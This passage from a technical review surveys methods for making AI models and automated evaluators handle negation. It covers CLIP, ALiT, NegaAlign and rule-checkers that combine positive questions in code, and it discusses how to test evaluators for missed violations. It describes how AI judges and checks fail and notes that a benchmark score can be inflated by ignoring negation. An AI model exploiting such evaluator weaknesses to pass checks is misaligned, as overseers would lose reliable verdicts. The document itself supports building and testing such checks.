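Pokhrel and colleagues use an object detector's labels to set c at the level of evidence where the object is as likely to be present as absent. If c is 0.27, a picture with evidence of 0.30 for a chair scores 0.24 for "no chair", and one with evidence of 0.22 scores 0.32.

CLIP's accuracy on the COCO questions rose from 39.3% to 70.3%, and to 78.7% when the method also used the four competing captions to judge how strong the evidence was. Three other 2026 methods that leave the encoders unchanged scored between 72.5% and 79.5%. An evaluator checking one picture against one rule has no competing captions, so 70.3% is the more relevant figure.

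Even that may be optimistic. When Pokhrel and colleagues replaced one wrong option with a caption that affirmed one visible object and denied another, accuracy fell to about 60% with either version of the method. An evaluator would face the same difficulty with a picture that shows the right scene but includes the forbidden object.

In retrieval, the right picture ranked first for 33.3% of negated captions, up from 25.0%. Deleting the negation and searching for the rest of the caption in two phrasings accounted for 6.8 points of this 8.3-point gain. Checking pictures for the negated object added only 1.5 points. A search engine can therefore improve its score on this benchmark by ignoring the negation, which supports Sammani and colleagues' objection to such scores.

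Evidence that an object is present also doesn't show whether a claim such as "a skier not looking at the camera" is true. On 440 descriptions that included negated properties, events and relations, a variant of the method scored 60.7% or 64.1%, depending on the splitter, against 58.0% for plain CLIP. Chance could explain either gain. Pokhrel and colleagues say they improved the ranking of captions but acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the method can verify a negated claim on its own.

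### Stronger corrections for confident answers

Language models often repeat their original answer to a negated question, especially when they were confident of it. Yoon and colleagues designed a training objective for this problem, called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It exaggerates the change that "not" already causes in the model's scores:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

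With β = 1, the target is what the model already does. ALiT uses the smallest β that puts another answer ahead of the original one by a fixed fraction of the original answer's lead.

Suppose that "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 for "What is the capital of Spain?", and that negating the question changes the scores to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still scores higher. If "Paris" must lead by half of the original 4-point gap, the changes have to be multiplied by β = 2, which gives target scores of 6 for "Madrid" and 8 for "Paris". If "Madrid" had started at 13 and lost the same 2 points, β would have to be 3.5. The model then trains to match the targets, with a penalty for changing its answers to ordinary questions.

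Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on negated questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. After training, the model changed its answer for 96.6% of new PopQA questions when they were negated, up from 58.1% before. On five other benchmarks, including two about pictures, the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. The model's average score on four tests of general ability fell slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

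Other training methods changed as many answers or more but had worse side effects. After direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, only about half of the changed answers on the five other benchmarks were still of the right type, such as a city. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers kept the type but made the model repetitive, and on PopQA a single answer made up about 92% of its responses within a category. When that was the answer to avoid, the model changed its answer 18.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% before training.

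ALiT raised that last figure to 40.2%, and to 67.1% when the favourite was a different answer. Its overall rates should fall between these two figures but are well above both, so only the direction of the change is reliable.

The test questions used the same four forms of negation as the dataset behind the training questions: "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The results therefore show that the training carries over to new subjects, but not whether it helps with "unless", "without" or "refrain from".

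### Teaching robots what to leave alone

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, report the largest gain of all. Their method, NegaAlign, trains a robot model to follow instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate" without any demonstrations of negated tasks. It works as follows:

1. A person pairs the negated instruction with a positive one that satisfies it, such as moving the hamburger, and with the one it rules out, moving the chips.
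2. A frozen copy of the model processes the same camera image under each positive instruction. The differences show which parts of the image matter to the choice.
3. Small added layers learn to adjust the negated instruction until the model represents those parts of the image as it would for the hamburger.

A gate in the added layers detects whether the instruction is negated, so positive instructions pass through almost unchanged. The third step targets the image because the instruction affects the robot's movements mainly through how the model represents what it sees. Without this alignment, success on negated instructions was only 21.35%.

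Li and colleagues also built NegaBench, a set of ten simulated scenarios in which a run succeeds only if the robot completes the task and respects the exclusion. NegaAlign raised the robot model π0.5's success rate on negated instructions from 2.60% to 88.45%. Training on actual demonstrations of the negated tasks gave 88.60%, but took 180 hours, compared with under five for NegaAlign. Two other models improved less, GR00T from 1.05% to 57.75% and π0 from 15.40% to 63.30%. On a physical robot arm, π0.5 rose from 12.4% to 88.8%.

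These figures don't show that the robots learned what "except" and "not" mean in general. NegaAlign trained on 13 hand-written negated instructions, which appear to be the same as the 13 groups of negated tasks in NegaBench. The stated aim is to adapt a model to "a given set of target negated instructions". For the physical robot, Li and colleagues retrained the layers on five new instructions matched to its five tasks. None of the reported comparisons uses a negated instruction outside the training set.

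A model could therefore have memorised that one sentence means "move the hamburger". It must at least have learned which object each sentence excluded, because some instructions are near-opposites. One is for a dumbbell that is neither red nor the biggest, and another is for one that is neither black nor the smallest. A fair test would train a model on these instructions and then test it on instructions that exclude a third colour.

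NegaAlign also needs a permitted alternative to align with, and the bare prohibitions that OpenVLA violated, such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", don't include one.

### Would these fixes help an evaluator?

The table applies the three tests to each fix. For positive statements, it gives performance before and after.

| Fix | New wordings | New domains | Positive statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
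| Fine-tuning CLIP on negated captions | Doubtful: one model wrote training and test captions | Some gains on other photographs | Retrieval 54.8% → 58.5%, or 54.2% with multiple-choice training |
| Steering CLIP | Short queries only | Ten unusual queries | Not reported; applies only to negated queries |
| SpaceVLM | Depends on the splitter | Video and X-rays | Retrieval unchanged |
| Positive evidence | Splitter trained outside the benchmarks | Video; no clear gain beyond objects | Retrieval unchanged |
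| ALiT | Same four forms of negation | Five other benchmarks | Original questions outside PopQA 37.2% → 37.4% |
| NegaAlign | No test found in the reported comparisons | New robot, but with new training | Success of π0.5 92.8% → 92.5% |

The X-ray test comes closest to an evaluator's task, because the model had to accept or reject a specific claim about a single picture. An evaluator would also need a pass mark that works across pictures and rules. The caption tests don't require one, because they only measure which caption or picture scores higher.

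ALiT and NegaAlign are further from evaluation. ALiT teaches a model to replace an answer, and NegaAlign teaches a robot to choose another action, whereas an evaluator has to decide whether someone else's action broke a rule. ALiT could also introduce new errors if the model learns to change its answer whenever it sees "not". In "do not leave the door unlocked", "not" and "un-" together require a locked door, and an evaluator that had learned to respond this way could wrongly mark locking the door as a violation.

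## How can a check be built and tested so that it does not depend on reading "not"?

An operator can avoid much of the trouble with "not" by asking the model only positive questions about what happened and handling the negation in ordinary code. The operator still has to turn the rule into the right questions, and a mistake in those questions affects every verdict, so the finished check needs a test that includes many violations.

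### Rebuilding one rule

Suppose a household robot has the rule "do not leave the knife on the counter or the stove on unless an adult is in the kitchen". Cameras photograph the kitchen when the robot finishes, and an evaluator checks the pictures. The operator can rebuild this check in four steps:

1. Fix the reading. "Unless" could apply to the stove alone or to both hazards. The operator decides that it applies to both, and that either hazard is enough to break the rule.
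2. List the conditions that matter: the knife on the counter, the stove on, an adult in the kitchen.
3. Ask about each one positively: "Is the knife on the counter?", "Is the stove on?", "Is an adult in the kitchen?"
4. Combine the answers in code:

violation = (knife on counter OR stove on) AND NOT (adult in kitchen)

The only negation left is in the code, where it has one fixed meaning. *Inverting the Shield* (2026), which generates safety tests from written policies, starts with a similar split, turning "Do not distribute drugs or firearms" into two separate rules.

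Suppose the knife is in the drawer, the stove is on and nobody is home. A check with a single question might use "Is it true that the robot did not leave the knife on the counter or the stove on without an adult present?" A judge could wrongly answer "yes" because the counter is clear or because it misreads how "not" and "without" combine. The answers to the three positive questions are "no", "yes" and "no", and the code computes a violation from them.

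*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) recorded an error of this type. Language models were asked to judge support conversations against rules written in Korean and English. One rule required the counsellor to end with a summary. Its negated version was that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". In one conversation the counsellor did summarise. Claude Haiku 4.5 noted this in its explanation but still answered "violated" when the rule was in negated Korean. It got the positive Korean version and both English versions right. Code that received a "yes" to "Does the counsellor summarise in the final turn?" would have passed the conversation.

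### When the judge can't tell

A cupboard door may hide the counter, so the judge needs a third answer, "can't tell". The code can then try both possible answers to each uncertain question. If the verdict is the same either way, the code returns it. Otherwise, it refers the case to a person.

| Knife on counter? | Stove on? | Adult in kitchen? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can't tell | Yes | No | Violation |
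| Can't tell | No | Yes | Pass |
| No | No | Can't tell | Pass |
| Can't tell | No | No | Refer |
| Yes | No | Can't tell | Refer |

Treating "not found" as "no" is simpler but biases the check, because anything unseen counts as absent. An unseen knife causes a missed violation, and an unseen adult causes a false alarm.

Suppose that in 1,000 runs with the stove off and no adult present, the robot leaves the knife on the counter 20 times, and the counter is hidden from view in a random tenth of all runs. Even if the judge makes no mistakes about what it can see, it will pass about two of the 20 violations if it assumes there is no knife whenever the counter is hidden. Treating every hidden counter as a violation would catch those two but wrongly flag about 98 compliant runs. Referring every run with a hidden counter to a person would require about 100 reviews.

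A judge may rarely choose "can't tell", just as GPT-5-mini never chose "uncertain" in Elkins and Chun's audit. The operator can work around this by asking another positive question, "Is the whole counter visible?" If the answer is "no", the code changes a "no" about the knife to "can't tell".

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, are similarly cautious with questions about a dialysis machine. Their software labels each proposed answer safe, a violation or unknown, and only "safe" counts as correct.

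### Leaving the reversal to code

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a judge this way in *TriggerBench*, which tests whether chatbots give useful reminders without being asked. In one conversation, a user puts a cello in a taxi's trunk and later mentions getting out, so the chatbot should remind the user about the cello. In another version, the driver has already reminded the user, so the chatbot should not mention it.

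To score the second version, they ask the judge, GPT-4o, whether the response gives the reminder, rather than whether the chatbot correctly withheld it. Software then scores "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1. They say they do this to keep the judge from struggling with negative logic, such as verifying that an action is absent.

They also had to show the judge only the response and the reminder to look for. Some conversations set a $50 spending limit, followed by an order for $30. A judge that saw the order would be asked whether the chatbot warned about breaking a limit that the order doesn't break.

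On 104 responses, the judge agreed with the two human annotators 94.2% and 93.3% of the time. The annotators, who were two of the researchers, agreed with each other 97.1% of the time. Only 24 of the responses came from conversations where the chatbot should have held back. The result supports the judge as a whole but doesn't show how much the reversal helped, because there was no negatively phrased judge for comparison.

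*LexRubric* divides the work similarly, since its judge only reports whether a fault is present and the scoring deducts the points afterwards.

Telling the model to do the reversal itself is riskier. *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* tested a prompt that told models to remove the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other option. On NegVQA's two-choice questions, the prompt helped two InternVL3 models but lowered Qwen3VL-2B's accuracy from 51.0% to 29.8%. Qwen3VL-2B may have often answered the positive question and then failed to switch, which would explain a score so far below guessing.

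If the model answers the positive question and code then switches to the other answer, the switch is never missed. On a two-choice test, this check's accuracy on negated questions would equal the model's accuracy on positive ones. For Qwen2-VL-72B on NegVQA, that would be 92.2% instead of 72.7%.

### Checkers that use a logic solver

Rules with many parts are tedious to rebuild by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) automates the process with a system called NSVIF. A language model lists the constraints in an instruction and writes a logical formula that connects them. It then writes a short program for each constraint that code can check, such as a word limit, and a short prompt for each that needs judgement, such as a positive tone. A solver combines the results.

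They tested it on 820 texts, of which 429 broke their instructions. The table shows results with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model.

| Method | Missed violations (of 429) | False alarms (of 391) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain judge | 347 (81%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Judge with an optimised prompt | 41 (10%) | 173 (44%) |
| Debate between three roles | 117 (27%) | 60 (15%) |
| Solver, with the model checking every constraint | 81 (19%) | 49 (13%) |
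| Solver, with programs where possible (NSVIF) | 23 (5%) | 18 (5%) |

The optimised prompt mostly replaced missed violations with false alarms. Debate and the solver reduced total errors much more, and adding programs reduced both types of error further.

NSVIF's F1 for recognising compliant texts was 94.8%, against 69.1% for the plain judge. The plain judge scored only 4.5 points more than the 64.6% it would have got by passing every text. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-Max, NSVIF also scored above 93%, more than 20 points ahead of the plain judges. The gap was only 7 points with DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering.

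Much of this improvement came from constraints such as word counts, which GPT-4.1 tended to estimate instead of counting, so the gains don't measure how well the method handles negation. Current judges may also have less room to improve, since the four that Canaverde and colleagues tested missed under 2% of violations.

### Where the translation can fail

NSVIF missed 23 violations, all because GPT-4.1 altered the text while passing it to the checking program, and the altered version obeyed the instruction. A developer could prevent this by having software pass the original text directly to the program.

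Weaker models fail earlier in the process. GPT-4o-mini misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it might check whether a text was about education by writing a program that searched for the word "education". Its F1 was 37.3% with NSVIF, compared with 66.6% as a plain judge.

A translation can also encode the wrong reading of an ambiguous rule. Hall and Eiers look for such rules by having a model translate each one into logic five times. A solver then searches for a situation that one translation allows and another forbids. For example, translations of a rule permitting temperatures from 33°C to 40°C differed on whether exactly 33°C and exactly 40°C were allowed. Of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, 12 had translations that weren't equivalent.

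For the kitchen rule, this method could find the case where the knife is on the counter, the stove is off and an adult is present. The robot complies if "unless" covers both hazards, but breaks the rule if it covers only the stove. An operator can probably answer a question about that case more easily than one about the scope of "unless".

All 12 requirements produced matching translations after a model reworded them. The new wording was therefore clearer to the model, but it may not express what the engineers meant, so the system sends it to a person for review. The method would also miss a rule that the model misread the same way all five times.

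Automatic checks catch only some errors in translating instructions into code. The system in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a program to find syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. But it relies on a language-model judge to decide whether the code matches the original instruction, so a misread "not" could go undetected if the judge misreads it too.

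For a full rulebook, the framework in *interwhen* (2026) requires that every rule have a checking program and that each program match its rule on all inputs. It also keeps a list of which program to run in which situation. An error in that list could leave a correct program unused.

Code gives the same verdict every time, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that the verdict can still be wrong. If someone writes "adult in kitchen" where the formula needs "NOT (adult in kitchen)", the check will always pass the dangerous cases. *ToolGuardian* recommends mutation testing, which deliberately introduces such errors to see whether the tests catch them. It also recommends scenarios from independent authors, who are less likely to share the rule writer's misunderstanding.

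In a related test, Hall and Eiers made 256 deliberate changes to their requirements, such as altering limits and removing conditions. The solver detected a difference from the original logic in 249 cases.

### What better prompts achieve

Changing the prompt is much easier than rebuilding the check, but the gains are smaller and less reliable. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) asked small, older models whether statements were true or false. They then added a warning to the prompt, such as "Pay attention to any negation", or a persona, such as a linguistic expert who understands negation words.

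The largest gain in overall accuracy was 3.17 points, from 57.8% to 60.9%, for a 2-billion-parameter Granite model. On statements containing misleading, unrelated words, a warning raised the same model's accuracy from 7.2% to 32.4%, which is still worse than guessing. Some prompts lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 66.9% to 68.6% with one warning but fell to 64.4% when it was prompted to act as a linguistic expert.

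*Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (October 2026) reduces a question such as "Which animal is not standing?" to the pattern "Which X is not Y?" The model gets three solved examples with a similar pattern, writes a one-sentence strategy and reuses that strategy for later questions of the same type.

| Model | NegVQA, plain prompt | NegVQA, with strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1% | 79.1% |
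| Qwen3VL-8B | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3VL-2B | 51.0% | 54.4% |

The method also helped on questions that express negation without "not", "no" or "without", with gains of 2.5 to 17.2 points.

The three larger models averaged 69.6% with the plain prompt, 74.2% with a randomly chosen pattern and strategy, and 77.0% with the matching strategy, so better understanding of each pattern may not explain most of the gain. One strategy tells the model to choose the "incorrect or less accurate number". That advice works on a test where every question is negated and has two options, but it would be harmful if an evaluator also applied it to positive questions.

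### Testing the finished check

A good test tries a rule with and without "not", each against cases that obey it and cases that break it. For the kettle, the rules are "put the kettle on the stove" and "do not put the kettle on the stove", and each is tested with the kettle on the stove and on the table. Different faults then produce different patterns of verdicts.

| Evaluator | "Put", on stove | "Put", on table | "Do not put", on stove | "Do not put", on table |
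| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ignores "not" | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Passes everything | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fails everything when the rule contains "not" | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Always sees the kettle on the table | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The scenes should come in pairs that differ only in the position of the kettle. Otherwise the evaluator might be reacting to the lighting or the length of the video. A tester should also report missed violations separately from false alarms, because an overall accuracy of 50% could mean the evaluator ignores "not", passes everything or always detects the kettle on the table.

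Changing only the rule can make general trouble applying criteria look like a failure to read negation. When *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reversed the grading criterion, the judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, flipped its verdict in fewer than a third of pairs. It flipped its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs when the criterion stayed the same and a response meant to satisfy it was replaced with one meant to violate it. The judge evidently had trouble applying criteria in general, though some of the generated responses may have been faulty.

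#### Varying the wording

A test that contains only "not" can't show how the evaluator handles "never", "without" or "unless". Han and Kim wrote each of 12 rules in two pairs of equivalent forms: a positive requirement and a negated sentence, and a condition and an exception. With English rules, six low-cost models changed their verdict between the positive and negated forms in 12.1% of cases, and between the condition and the exception in 11.0%. With Korean rules, the rates were 14.1% and 14.9%.

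This comparison needs no answer key. If two rules mean the same thing but get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong, so a flip rate of 12.1% implies that at least 6% of the verdicts were wrong. This holds only if the two forms are equivalent. Claude wrote all the forms, and no person reviewed them before the test.

Some verdicts changed even between identical requests, most often for GPT-5.4 nano, so a tester should repeat each item to measure how much variation is unrelated to wording. Stronger models may do better. On the constructed cases, Claude Opus 5.5, which reasoned before answering, never changed its verdict between the positive and negated English forms.

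#### Varying the presentation

An evaluator should return the same verdict when only the presentation changes, for instance when the same video frames are combined into one picture instead of shown separately. An evaluator that always answers "fail" would meet this requirement, so *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from *TriggerBench*'s) also tests whether the verdict changes when the outcome does.

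A simulator recorded an agent completing a task in a simple grid world, then replayed the same actions in a slightly changed world, so that the agent failed. The table shows results for four of the ten judges on 18 such pairs of successful and failed runs. The first number in each cell is for a single combined picture and the second is for separate pictures.

| Judge | Accepted the successful run | Judged both runs correctly | Same verdict in both formats |
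| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 6% / 6% | 6% / 6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 28% / 78% | 22% / 72% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% / 67% | 67% / 67% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% / 67% | 0% / 0% | 67% |

GPT-5.4 was the most consistent because it rejected nearly everything. Qwen3-32B accepted every run in the combined format, including all the failures. GPT-4o's verdicts differed greatly between the two formats, but the prompts and run conditions also differed.

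In a larger test with 432 pairs, where the judges also had reference material, GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly in 32.2% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Much of the difficulty was visual. On another 98 pairs, GPT-5.4's score rose from 46.9% to 76.5% when it received a description of the simulator's state instead of pictures. Newer models may do better, but the same test would reveal whether one gives the same verdict every time.

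For the kettle rule, a tester could film the same scene from two angles and check that the verdict stays the same, then move the kettle and check that the verdict changes.

### How many violations are enough?

If an evaluator misses a share p of violations, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of catching all n violations in a test, provided the cases are independent. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper limit on p, with 95% confidence, after a test with no misses:

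(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Violations tested | Missed | Upper limit on the miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Only violations count towards n, because a check can only miss a violation. A tester who wants the 1% limit on the miss rate to hold separately for "not", "never", "without" and "unless" needs 300 violations for each word, or 1,200 in all. Limiting the false-alarm rate in the same way also requires 1,200 compliant cases.

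The cases also have to be independent and representative. If a tester makes 300 violations by varying 30 scenes ten times each, and the evaluator either catches or misses all ten versions of a scene, the test provides only 30 independent cases and the limit is 9.5%. Han and Kim warn that their constructed cases share templates and are not independent samples. The grid-world researchers allowed for this by treating all versions of a run as one group when calculating their margins of error.

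Collecting representative violations can take a lot of work. If 2% of real runs break the rule, a tester needs to label about 15,000 runs to find 300 violations. Staging them takes less work, but a staged violation is often more obvious than an accidental one, such as a kettle that ends up half on the edge of the stove behind a cupboard door. An evaluator that catches all 300 staged violations could therefore still miss more than 1% of real ones.
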